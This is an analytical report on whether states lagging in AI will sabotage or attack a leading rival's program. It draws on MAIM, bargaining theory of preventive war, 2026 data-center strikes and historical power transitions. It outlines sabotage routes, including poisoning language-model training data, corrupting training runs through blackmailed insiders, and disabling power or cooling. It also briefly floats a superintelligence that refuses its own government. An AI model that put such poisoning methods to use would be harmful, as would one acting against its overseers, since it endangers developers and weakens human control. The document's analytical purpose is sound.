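# Does the Rarity of Preventive War Predict Restraint Toward Leading AI Programs?

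## What exactly is being forecast?

Some analysts forecast that a state falling behind in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will sabotage or attack the leading state's program before the lead becomes decisive. Skeptics expect restraint because states have seldom gone to war to stop a rival's rise, even when the stakes looked enormous. The debate mostly concerns the United States, which leads in AI, and China, which is closest behind. The best-known version of the forecast is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It holds that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance and that this threat can deter such bids. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, places that forecast at the high end of expert opinion and a study from RAND, an American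 policy research institute, at the low end.

The two sides often argue about different events. MAIM covers everything from a hacked training run to a missile strike, whereas the skeptics' best evidence concerns wars.

### Preventive war and preemptive attack

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later and prefers to fight now. It may face no danger this year, since its concern is the future balance of power. A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes the enemy will strike within days or hours.

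Israel fought a preventive war against Egypt in 1956 and a preemptive one in 1967. In September 1955 Egypt announced a large purchase of Soviet-bloc arms. Israeli leaders expected the military balance to turn against them once the Egyptian army had absorbed the weapons, and in October 1956 Israel invaded the Sinai peninsula alongside Britain and France. Cross-border raids and a blockade of Israeli shipping also influenced the decision. Such mixed motives are common, which is one reason scholars' lists of preventive wars differ. Before Israel attacked on June 5, 1967, Egypt had moved its army into Sinai, and Israeli leaders said they expected an assault. The Israeli air force destroyed most of Egypt's planes on the ground. Historians still dispute whether Egypt would have struck, but whether an attack counts as preemptive depends on what the attacker believed.

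Every preventive war is a response to a power shift, a change over time in what each state could win by fighting. The two states could in principle avoid war by agreeing on a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting would. But they face a commitment problem, because the rising state cannot bind itself now not to use its greater power later. Suppose the leader in AI promises never to use its systems to overthrow the laggard's government. The promise only matters once the leader has the power to break it, and by then the laggard may have no way to punish a breach. Patell and Guest add that the officials who made the promise may have left office or changed their minds by then.

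Most imagined attacks on an AI program are preventive, since nobody expects the program itself to attack. A less clear case appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, where Brundage warns that a state may feel it must strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. If that state expected the rival to attack as soon as it could, its own strike would be closer to preemption, and the rarity of preventive war would be a poor guide to how likely that strike was.

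### Three outcomes and two directions

Participants in the debate tend to conflate three outcomes, the largest of which is war. A limited strike, such as Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, is an open military attack on particular facilities by a state that does not intend a wider war. Sabotage is covert or deniable damage to a program by cyber or physical means. The standard example is Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. "Preventive attack" covers preventive war, limited strikes and sabotage when the aim is to stop a rival's rise.

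These outcomes carry very different risks for the attacker. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that the source of a large missile strike would be obvious, while cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations could stay covert. A victim who cannot identify the attacker has trouble threatening punishment. So a state that would never start a war over AI might still corrupt a rival's training run, and both camps could then claim to have been right, because the rival's program malfunctioned and no war took place. The categories also describe what the attacker intends, but a limited strike can grow into a war if the victim retaliates, so the chance of escalation needs a separate estimate.

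Some hostile acts fall outside all three. Stealing a model's weights, the numerical values that hold its capabilities, helps a trailing program catch up but leaves the leader's program running. Sanctions and export controls on chips slow a rival without damaging anything it already has.

The attacker can also be either a laggard trying to stop a lead from forming or a leader trying to keep the lead it has. MAIM is mainly a forecast about laggards, but two precedents that Hendrycks and colleagues cite involve leaders. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s considered crippling China's nuclear program. In both cases the would-be attacker was ahead in nuclear weapons, and neither attack took place. A leader that attacks a weaker rival has less to fear from retaliation than a laggard that attacks the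 strongest state in the system, so a rate of attack by leaders can't be applied to laggards, or the reverse, without further argument.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among the cases in which it could have occurred. The reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to the new one to supply a base rate. Calculating a base rate for preventive war requires counting the power shifts that did not lead to one as well as those that did.

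The answer can depend heavily on what is counted. Suppose there were 20 power shifts, each lasting 20 years, and declining states started 4 preventive wars, at most one per shift. In 5 of the shifts, the declining state's leaders believed that the change would be decisive, and 3 of the wars occurred in those 5. In 11 of the 20 shifts, the declining state made some kind of preventive attack, whether a war, a limited strike or sabotage.

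| What the forecaster counts | Cases | Occurrences | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive wars, per year of power shift | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Preventive wars, per power shift | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Preventive wars, per shift that leaders thought decisive | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Preventive attacks of any kind, per power shift | 20 | 11 | 55% |

All four figures correctly describe the same history. The 1% and 20% figures are nearly the same claim in different units, because a 1% chance each year compounds to about 18% over 20 years (1 − 0.99²⁰). Someone who quotes the yearly figure to show that war is rare therefore has no factual disagreement with someone who quotes the figure per shift to show that it is not.

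The 60% does reflect a different judgment, namely that only shifts that looked decisive at the time resemble the AI case. That may well be the right class, but narrowing the class to more similar cases makes the estimate less stable. It has only five cases, and if one of the three wars had not happened, the rate would fall to 40%. The last row keeps the 20 shifts but widens the outcome, which changes the question from the skeptics' to the one MAIM raises.

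### The present position, and what a rival could hit

In late 2026 American companies build the most capable AI systems, and China is the closest competitor. Patell and Guest note that the United States has several advantages in AI development, and that a small lead might compound into a much larger one. China is spending heavily to keep up. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Beijing was preparing a five-year, roughly $295 billion plan for a national network of data centers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Cotton Alleges Chinese Influence Behind U.S. Data Center Backlash* (2026). Russia is further back. Sberbank, a bank and one of Russia's two main AI developers, estimates that it is up to nine months behind the American and Chinese leaders, though it may be understating the gap.

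Private firms do most of this work, which makes it harder to speak of a state's "program". Foreign governments may not care much about the distinction between a firm and its state. Patell and Guest cite research finding that, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo system beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

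Several American developers say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Neither term marks a sharp threshold. Each contributor to the AGI collection was free to define AGI separately, so a forecast that a laggard will attack "before AGI" has a somewhat unclear end date.

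Rivals are said to fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its preferred outcomes on every rival and keep that position. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of danger. AI-designed weapons might let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked. Or they might defeat the deterrents themselves, for instance by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by intercepting missiles that survived a first strike. A state that lost its deterrent would survive only if the leader allowed it. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is technically likely, but a laggard's government could be alarmed without proof that it is possible. A recent disclosure probably added to such fears. Citing a Financial Times article, Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*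 that, according to American officials, these two leading developers had built software able to break some of the encryption standards that protect financial systems, communications and national security information. That is far short of a decisive strategic advantage, but people imagine such an advantage being built from capabilities of this kind.

Computing facilities are the most visible of the targets an attacker could choose. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories have modeled how two rival states might degrade each other's AI capacity, and Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) summarizes their estimates. Project Rainier, the Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, holds the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws about 751 megawatts, and its address is fixed and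 public.

Power and cooling may be easier to hit than the chips. Mint's *Decoded* explains that damage to either can shut a facility even if its servers are intact. According to TIME's *Exclusive Report*, Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government, claimed that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months to a year. Gladstone also claimed that China, which makes many of the critical components, could then delay the replacements. The firm redacted the details of the attack, so outsiders cannot check the $20,000 figure.

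A state could also attack more quietly by corrupting the models themselves. Help Net Security cites research which found that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned samples to corrupt a language model in training, however large the training set. Gupta describes security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of five levels on a RAND scale for protecting model weights, which is probably too low to stop a capable state. The scale measures resistance to theft, but an intruder who could copy the weights might also be able to tamper with them. Finally, a state could target skilled researchers, who take years to replace. Mueller lists assassination among the attacks that a state might hope to deny.

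### Attacks on AI facilities so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a state attacking an American or Chinese frontier program, meaning one that builds the most capable models, in order to slow it down. This is weak evidence of restraint, because saboteurs try to make damage look like an accident and companies have reasons to keep quiet about intrusions. The closest thing to a report of sabotage came from Gladstone AI, which told TIME it had learned of a failed attack on one component of a top American company's data center. The attack would have closed the site for months had it worked. Gladstone did not name the attacker, and nobody else seems to have corroborated the story. In June 2026, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate whether China was behind American opposition to new data centers. He offered no proof, and funding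 protesters would not be sabotage anyway.

States openly bombed data centers in the Gulf, Iran, Ukraine and Russia in 2026, but each attack took place during a war that had begun for other reasons.

Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, and a third in Bahrain suffered damage. Iran's Fars news agency said the sites supported American military and intelligence work, a claim TechRadar reported in *Iran state media claims strikes on AWS data centers were deliberate* but could not verify. That motive has little to do with the pace of AI research. Iran later threatened a $30 billion data center in the Emirates belonging to Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure venture. A strike there would have been closer to the kind of event being forecast, but Iran had not carried one out as of June.

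On the night of April 5–6, an American-Israeli strike hit the data center at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, which supports Iran's national AI platform, according to Iranian media accounts in Anews' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026). Al Jazeera's *ضربة في قلب جامعة شريف بطهران* (2026) quotes the university's president as saying he believed the enemy wanted to deny Iran AI technology. If he was right, a leader in AI attacked a country far behind it. But he speaks for the side that was attacked, and the United States and Israel say they aimed at capabilities linked to the war. Iran's science minister counted at least 30 damaged universities, so the AI center was hardly singled out.

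Russian strikes on data centers in Ukraine disrupted the internet and television broadcasts there, according to Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026). Ukraine struck Russian data centers soon afterward, in October. Between October 8 and 11, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers of Yandex, the Russian technology company, which housed all of the company's working supercomputers. On October 14 they hit Sberbank's center at Balakovo, the planned home of Russia's largest supercomputer. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters dispatch, described the attacks as apparently directed at Russia's hopes of matching American and Chinese AI. But President Zelensky presented the first Yandex strike as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian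 data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026). His explanation is credible, because each side was already bombing the other's refineries and power stations, Ukraine was not competing for a lead in AI, and Russia did not have one.

The damage still gives some idea of what a limited strike can achieve. In October most experts expected repairs to take months, if not years, according to Fortune. By November operators had restored most services. The facilities had held roughly 11% of Russia's data center capacity, and full repair could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Russian AI work could be delayed for more than six months if the drones reached the supercomputers, because sanctions make the chips hard to replace. In the days after the strikes, neither company would say whether the drones had reached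 them.

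## Why do some analysts expect a laggard to attack?

No attack on a frontier program has been confirmed, so the analysts who expect one reason from incentives. They think a laggard would rather take risks now than depend forever on the leader's goodwill, and that the leader could do little to reassure it. MAIM is both a prediction and a policy proposal, so it helps to consider the prediction first.

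### The case for sabotage by default

Hendrycks and colleagues think a leading AI project endangers the laggard whether or not the leader can control what it builds. A leader that controls a superintelligence might achieve a "strategic monopoly", their term for a position in which rivals are at its mercy. A leader that loses control might get everyone killed. So the laggard has reason to fear the project even if it trusts the leader's intentions. Few earlier power shifts carried a similar risk, because a rival's new railways or battleships could not destroy its neighbors by accident.

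The laggard also has to learn about the project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be fairly easy, because an undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, would let a state spy on most AI companies. The laggard could then start with covert sabotage. Blackmailed employees might tamper with training data, and hackers might degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Because the results of training are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, the developer might not suspect an attack. If covert sabotage failed, the laggard could openly hack cooling systems or nearby power plants. It could then consider missiles, though Hendrycks and colleagues think it would probably not need them.

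They also doubt that the leader could protect itself. No defense currently stops hypersonic missiles from reaching an above-ground data center. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still compromise it. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction or threaten something else the leader values.

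Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will disable any project that threatens them, and that a leader who expects this may hold back. They give the least support for the claim that a state with the motive and means to attack would actually do so. They write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", but neither of the nuclear-age precedents they cite, Russell's proposal and the American plans against China, led to an attack. Their argument is incomplete without an explanation of when an attack is worth the risks and losses, which the theory of preventive war can provide.

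### Prediction and proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues are not entirely consistent about whether MAIM exists yet. In their abstract they write that it "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, but in an appendix they call it a dynamic that "may soon exist". They advocate keeping AI programs vulnerable and the threat of sabotage believable, so that nobody makes a bid for dominance, and they deny advocating attacks on other countries' facilities.

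To that end, they want states to prepare more cyberattacks against AI projects and to make clear how a conflict over AI would escalate. They also want states to agree not to fortify data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. To reduce the harm of any attack, they would put data centers far from cities and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

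In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney calls the forecast "descriptive MAIM" and the recommendation "normative MAIM". He reviews several critiques of the paper and a reply by Hendrycks and Khoja, and notes that some responses have confused the two claims. Someone who accepts the forecast might still reject the recommendation and want data centers hardened against the sabotage they expect. Following the recommendations would also change the forecast, since a laggard with cyberattacks ready is probably more likely to use one. An estimate of what happens by default should exclude that effect.

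Sabotage is attractive because it can be done quietly, but quiet sabotage is a poor deterrent. A leader that mistakes an attack for a software bug has no reason to slow down and will probably run the training again.

Successful deterrence is also hard to tell apart from a threat that never existed, because neither leaves a record of attacks. The absence of attacks fits MAIM if the leader slowed its program out of fear, but counts against it if the leader pressed ahead and its rivals did nothing even though they believed its lead was becoming decisive. American companies have pressed ahead openly, which is some evidence against the claim that MAIM already operates. But Chinese leaders may not yet believe any project is close to giving the United States a decisive advantage, in which case MAIM has not had a real test.

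### Why a race might provoke an attack

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. A month later, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argued that the usual case for such a race defeats itself. Advocates of the race assume that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put survival first. If both assumptions are true, China and Russia must see an American project as a threat to their existence, and have as much reason to stop it as the United States has to finish it. Some American advocates openly seek military advantage. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2024 called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

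An attack on the United States could bring nuclear retaliation, which might be as bad for the attacker as losing the race. Katzke and Futerman reply that the attacker might hope Washington's own fear of a nuclear exchange would keep the war limited. The attacker could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons to destroy enough infrastructure to erase the American lead. They call such an attack preemptive, but it would be preventive, since its target is a future lead.

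These analysts see three ways the leader might avoid an attack, and find none of them reassuring. Rivals might not have grasped the importance of superintelligence, but then the leader would have nobody to race against. The leader might hide its project, but its power use, construction, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Or rivals might see no need to attack because they expect to win the race themselves, but then the race would have to be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

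The case for expecting an attack is conditional. Katzke and Futerman show that someone who wants to race because superintelligence would be decisive cannot also assume that rivals will do nothing to stop it. They do not try to show that superintelligence would be decisive, or that Chinese leaders think so. Their evidence on how laggards would behave includes a war game in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, because players lose little when a simulated war goes badly.

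Timing also complicates the case for expecting an attack. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage requires a very rapid jump in capability, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one. But such a jump might be over before rivals noticed it. Delaney thinks there is a middle range, in which the transition takes months or years and China probably has time to respond.

Katzke and Futerman are fairly hopeful. They model the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it were sure the other would. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. A state therefore does better by racing only if it expects its rival to race. But assurance is hard to get, and the theory of preventive war explains why a sincere promise may not provide it.

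### Why a promise may not be enough

If one state would win a war 70% of the time, the other could concede about 70% of what they disagree over and spare both of them the losses. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, and gave two main reasons why rational states sometimes fight anyway. One is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and incentives to misrepresent it. The other is the commitment problem.

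Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both reasons to AI. Satellites can show roughly how large a data center is but not which algorithms run inside it, so each side may misjudge the other's strength. Delaney considers the commitment problem more serious because he thinks a state that develops superintelligence alone is more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In a comment on the post, a reader who had looked into the same question put the chance below 10%, mainly because nuclear retaliation is so hard to rule out.

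A simple inequality captures Fearon's reasoning about preventive war. Suppose everything the two states dispute, now and in the future, is worth 1 in total. The declining state has one period left before the shift in power. It gives that period a weight of 1 − d and everything afterward a weight of d.

If it fights now, it wins everything for good with probability p and pays a cost c, so fighting is worth p − c. If it stays at peace, the most its rival can concede now is the whole of this period's stakes, worth 1 − d. After the shift the declining state expects to keep a share v of the rest, worth d × v. It attacks if

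p − c > (1 − d) + d × v

The right-hand side is the laggard's payoff from the best peace deal the leader can credibly offer, because nothing would hold the leader to a promise of more than v after the shift.

Suppose p = 0.5 and d = 0.95. If war costs 0.1, fighting is worth 0.4, and the most the rival can concede now is 0.05. The remaining 0.35 would have to come from the future, so the declining state attacks if it expects v to be below about 0.37 (0.35 ÷ 0.95). If war costs 0.45, fighting is worth only 0.05, which the rival can concede now. Even a state that expects to keep nothing afterward (v = 0) is indifferent between war and peace in that case.

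This can happen even if neither side misjudges the other. Fearon also points out that the declining state attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once its rival is stronger, not because it expects a later invasion. An AI leader with no wish to conquer anyone could therefore still provoke an attack if the laggard expected to lose every later dispute over trade, territory or its own form of government.

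The speed of the shift in power matters as well as its size. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the surplus that peace preserves. In its model of preventive war, fighting destroys a fraction of the stakes. If that fraction is a tenth and both states are patient, the declining state fights when its chance of winning will fall by more than about 11 percentage points in the next period. If fighting destroys 45%, the chance would have to fall by more than about 82 points, which is impossible for a state that starts with an even chance.

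In the simple inequality, a slower shift lowers d because more of the stakes fall before the rival becomes stronger. The table lists the values of v at which a state attacks if it has an even chance of winning.

| Cost of war (c) | Rapid shift (d = 0.95) | Slower shift (d = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Attacks if v is below 0.37 | Attacks if v is below 0.14 |
| 0.2 | Attacks if v is below 0.26 | Indifferent at v = 0 |
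| 0.3 | Attacks if v is below 0.16 | Never attacks |
| 0.45 | Indifferent at v = 0 | Never attacks |

### What the laggard expects to keep, and what an attack would cost

The same shift in military power can lead to war or peace, because v also depends on which state sets the terms afterward. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall from 50% to 30%, and war would cost each side 0.1. After the shift, the declining state would accept any settlement worth at least 0.2 (0.3 − 0.1), and its rival would concede up to 0.4 to avoid a war. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands, so v = 0.2, and at d = 0.95 the declining state would attack now. In Powell's model, the declining state makes the offers, so v = 0.4 and it would stay at peace.

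A decisive strategic advantage would remove that ambiguity. The laggard would have no chance in a later war and the leader would lose little by fighting one, so v would be close to zero regardless of which side made the offers. If the laggard's nuclear deterrent still worked, v could be much higher, because the leader would suffer heavy losses in any war it started. v would also be higher if the laggard expected to catch up or to reverse the shift later. This may be why Delaney suggests that Russia, which has little hope of competing in AI, could have more reason to attack than China.

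But a low v is not enough to justify a war that costs 0.45, and a nuclear war between the United States and China could easily cost more than that. If a major war were its only way to attack, the laggard would give in. The inequality therefore predicts an attack only if the laggard has a less costly option.

Sabotage could be that option. Suppose it has a 10% chance of leading to a war that causes a loss of 0.9, for an expected loss of 0.09. Victory in the model wins the laggard everything for good, but successful sabotage may only delay the leader. Suppose, then, that sabotage has a 0.5 probability of success, that success restores an even division of the stakes, and that failure leaves the laggard with nothing. The attack is then worth 0.16 (0.5 × 0.5 − 0.09), and at d = 0.95 the laggard attacks only if v is below about 0.12. A lead that looked decisive would still meet that condition.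 If the chance of escalation were 30%, the expected loss would be 0.27, and sabotage would be worse than doing nothing even at v = 0. The result therefore depends heavily on how likely sabotage is to escalate, which nobody has measured for attacks on a frontier AI program.

The leader can also reduce the laggard's incentive to attack. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength if doing so prevents an attack. European powers sometimes did this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries by letting their rivals take compensating territory. An AI leader could slow down or share its systems, and MAIM in effect predicts that fear of sabotage will push it toward slowing down. Delaney suggests another remedy, a superintelligence that would refuse to help its own government subdue other countries. The laggard would need to verify that the refusal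 was real and that the leader could not train it away.

Fearon concludes that preventive motives probably made German leaders more willing to risk a war in 1914 and did not cause one by themselves. The leaders feared the growth of Russian power, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. A laggard in AI might similarly approve bolder sabotage than it otherwise would and hope that the leader did not retaliate.

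### Delaney's estimate

Delaney is one of the few analysts who have put numbers on the forecast, with the United States as the leader and China as the laggard. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to end either Communist Party rule or China's standing as a great power. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will set American AI development back six months or more. If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will give way. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that all three happen.

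He sees reasons to expect an attack and reasons to doubt one at each step. He expects Chinese leaders to follow American AI closely, but thinks they may find talk of decisive advantages too speculative to act on. The case for attacking seems strong to him, but he thinks a cautious government would find an attack hard to carry out. He thinks Americans would strongly prefer a negotiated slowdown to a major war, though hawks in Washington might prevail.

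The 25% is the chance that Chinese attacks will force the United States to slow down. The chance that China will attack effectively is 42%, the product of the 70% and the first 60%. The chance of an attempt must be higher, because that 60% combines the decision to attack with the success of the attack. If China would decide to attack 80% of the time and succeed in 75% of those cases, the chance of an attempt would be 70% times 80%, or 56%.

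Delaney describes the three steps as largely independent, but multiplying their probabilities doesn't require independence if each is the chance of a step given the ones before it. The final 60% is the doubtful number. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. If so, China would mostly attack when the United States was likely to give way, and 60% would be too low.

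The table shows how much this could matter if the United States would give way in 60% of possible situations and resist in the other 40%. It keeps the overall chance of an effective attack at 42% and varies how well China can tell the two kinds of situation apart. In the last row, a crisis such as a war over Taiwan makes China more willing to attack and the United States less willing to yield.

| China's position | Attacks if the U.S. would give way | Attacks if the U.S. would resist | Effective attack | Effective attack, and the U.S. gives way |
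|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot predict the American response | 60% | 60% | 42% | 25% |
| Predicts it fairly well | 80% | 30% | 42% | 34% |
| Predicts it perfectly | 100% | 0% | 42% | 42% |
| Attacks mostly during a crisis | 50% | 75% | 42% | 21% |

Delaney includes threats when he defines his conclusion, but his calculation counts only cases in which an attack has already caused a delay. It leaves out the possibility that the United States might slow down because it feared an attack that never came, which is the outcome Hendrycks and colleagues hope for. It also leaves out the possibility that China might sabotage American programs simply to gain ground, without expecting to lose its independence. Both omissions make his figures too low for the events they are meant to cover. He also sets no deadline, so nobody can convert the 42% into a yearly rate.

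The inputs are also one analyst's judgment. Lowering both the 70% and the first 60% by ten points would reduce the chance of an effective attack to 30%, and raising both by ten points would increase it to 56%.

Delaney's 42% covers attacks ranging from hacking a training run to a nuclear explosion high above the United States, and he thinks China is far less likely to choose the more violent ones. He gives no separate probability for an open strike, but very little of the 42% has to involve war. His estimate could still be right even if states continue to start preventive wars as rarely as skeptics say.

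## How often have great powers fought to stop a rival's rise?

In any given year, a major power has been very unlikely to go to war with another because it feared the other's rise. But that fear contributed to about half of the wars on the best-known list of contests between rising and established powers. The gap between these findings depends mostly on which wars count as preventive and which years of peace are included in the comparison.

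### Deciding whether a war was preventive

In *Preventive War* (2011), Levy prefers the term "preventive strategy" to "preventive war" because most wars have several causes. "Preventive war" would fit a war that fear of decline alone was enough to cause, but he can think of no such war, so the historical rate by that standard is zero. He therefore also applies the term to wars in which the preventive motive was the primary cause.

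Other scholars use the term "preventive war" even where no state fears a shift in power. Levy cites Jonathan Renshon, who includes action against any grave threat to national security, even a loss of prestige, and Paul Schroeder, who includes wars to rescue a collapsing international order. These definitions produce more cases, but many of the added cases have little in common with a laggard's fear of a rival's AI program.

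Even with an agreed definition, researchers have to work out what leaders feared. Historians can read the leaders' papers, but a statistical study needs a measure that works for many pairs of states. In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Lemke (2003) wrote that nobody had yet tested the motive statistically. He defined it in measurable terms and found that it was often present when wars broke out but had no consistent effect on the probability of war.

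Levy criticizes studies of this kind for combining everything that makes a state powerful into a single index. Measures based on the size of armies, economies and populations also miss sudden jumps in strength. Japan worried in 1904 about Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway, and Israel worried in 1955 about the arms Egypt had just bought. The standard indicators would show little change in either case, and they would probably miss a breakthrough in AI too.

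Bell and Johnson reached the opposite result in a later test, *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). They built a model to predict states' future power, since a declining state reacts to what it expects as well as to what it can already see. They found that a state becomes more likely to attack another state whose expected chance of winning a future war is rising. Their measure is closer to the theory than one based only on observed power, although the model's predictions may differ from what leaders believed at the time. Neither result settles how often preventive wars occur, because a motive can raise the risk of war considerably and still leave it very small.

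### Fear of decline in the largest wars

Scholars who study the most destructive wars make the strongest claims for preventive motives. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argues that such wars typically begin when a dominant military power believes it is entering a deep and lasting decline. He traces both world wars in Europe to German fears of Russia's long-term growth. As Levy explains, Copeland also expects declining states to attack more readily when only two powers dominate. When there are several strong powers, a declining state can look for allies, and attacking a rival could leave it weakened and vulnerable to a third power.

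In *Logics of War* (2013), Alex Weisiger uses statistics and case studies to argue that wars arising from commitment problems tend to be unusually long and deadly, because the declining state distrusts any settlement that leaves its rival able to grow. His cases include Paraguay's war against its neighbors in the 1860s and the Second World War. If he is right, a low rate of preventive war would understate the danger, since the few that occur do much of the damage.

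But neither book can show how often decline leads to war, because Weisiger studies wars that had already begun and Copeland mainly explains why major wars break out. A historian who looks for fear of a rising rival in the years before a war will often find it, but might have found just as much if peace had lasted.

Britain did not fight to stop the rise of the United States, although Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, regretted that it had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could have cut American power down to "manageable proportions". In January 1896, during a dispute over Venezuela's border, he warned his finance minister that war with America had become more than a possibility. If war had followed, historians would probably now routinely cite these remarks as evidence of a preventive motive. Instead, Britain gave way in a series of disputes in the Americas, partly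 because it faced more pressing threats closer to home.

### Twelve wars in sixteen rivalries

The most widely quoted count, by the political scientist Graham Allison and his colleagues at Harvard, includes rivalries that stayed peaceful. They identified 16 cases over the past 500 years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling one. Twelve ended in war, according to the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*. The trap is named after the Greek historian Thucydides, who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens.

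Allison's 12 wars are not all preventive. He counts a war regardless of who started it or why, and in most of his cases the rising power attacked. The table shows who started the fighting and whether fear of decline plausibly contributed. The last column is a judgment based mainly on the Belfer Center's summaries, but also on Levy's view of Japan in 1904 and Copeland's views of Germany in 1939 and Japan in 1941.

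| War | Ruling power | Rising power | Who opened the fighting | Fear of decline a motive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hapsburg-Valois Wars, 1519–59 | France | Hapsburgs | France, through allies | Yes |
| Ottoman-Hapsburg wars, from 1526 | Hapsburgs | Ottoman Empire | Ottoman Empire | No |
| Sweden in the Thirty Years' War, 1630–48 | Hapsburgs | Sweden | Sweden | Arguable |
| Anglo-Dutch Wars, 1652–74 | Dutch Republic | England | England | No |
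| Anglo-French wars, 1689–1763 | France | Britain | Varied | Arguable |
| French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars, 1792–1815 | Britain | France | France | No |
| Crimean War, 1853–56 | Britain and France | Russia | Ottoman Empire, then Britain and France | Yes |
| Franco-Prussian War, 1870–71 | France | Prussia | France | Yes |
| Japan's wars with China (1894) and Russia (1904) | China and Russia | Japan | Japan | Yes, in 1904 |
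| First World War, 1914–18 | Britain, with France and Russia | Germany | Austria-Hungary, then Germany | Yes |
| Second World War in Europe, 1939–45 | Britain, France and the Soviet Union | Germany | Germany | Arguable |
| Second World War in the Pacific, 1941–45 | United States | Japan | Japan | Yes |

In three cases the ruling power fought at least partly to check the rising one. King Francis I of France encouraged his allies to invade Hapsburg lands after Charles of Spain became Holy Roman emperor and threatened to surround France. Britain and France went to war in 1854 because they feared Russia would take over much of the declining Ottoman Empire. In 1870 France declared war on Prussia, which had expanded rapidly during the 1860s. The Belfer Center calls only the 1870 war preventive, though the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck provoked the French attack because he wanted a war to unite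 Germany.

In another three cases, a state that Allison classes as rising attacked because it expected to fall behind. He classes Japan as rising relative to Russia, but in 1904 Japanese leaders saw Russia's railway, growing Pacific fleet and fortifications at Port Arthur as threats that would soon get worse. A state can rise against one rival while declining against another, as Germany did in 1914, or gain some kinds of power while losing others.

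The three arguable cases could add to the total. Sweden's king told his nobles that they had to resist the Hapsburg advance before it reached their borders. Britain joined a war in 1701 to keep a French prince off the Spanish throne, because his rule there would have greatly strengthened France. Copeland would also include Hitler's war, which Copeland sees as a response to the Soviet Union's growth, whereas the Belfer Center emphasizes Hitler's desire for territory. So the number of preventive wars in Allison's set could range from zero, by Levy's strictest standard, to nine.

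Critics object to the set of cases as well as to how people use it. *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth* (Hanania, 2021) faults it for unclear definitions, omitted variables and selection bias. *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* (Chan, 2021) raises similar concerns about selection and measurement. Graduate students and faculty at New York University who re-examined the project found that it defines war fairly precisely, as a conflict with at least 1,000 deaths a year, but gives no formal test for a "rising" or a "ruling" power. The project relied on history books and deferred to one multivolume work when historians disagreed.

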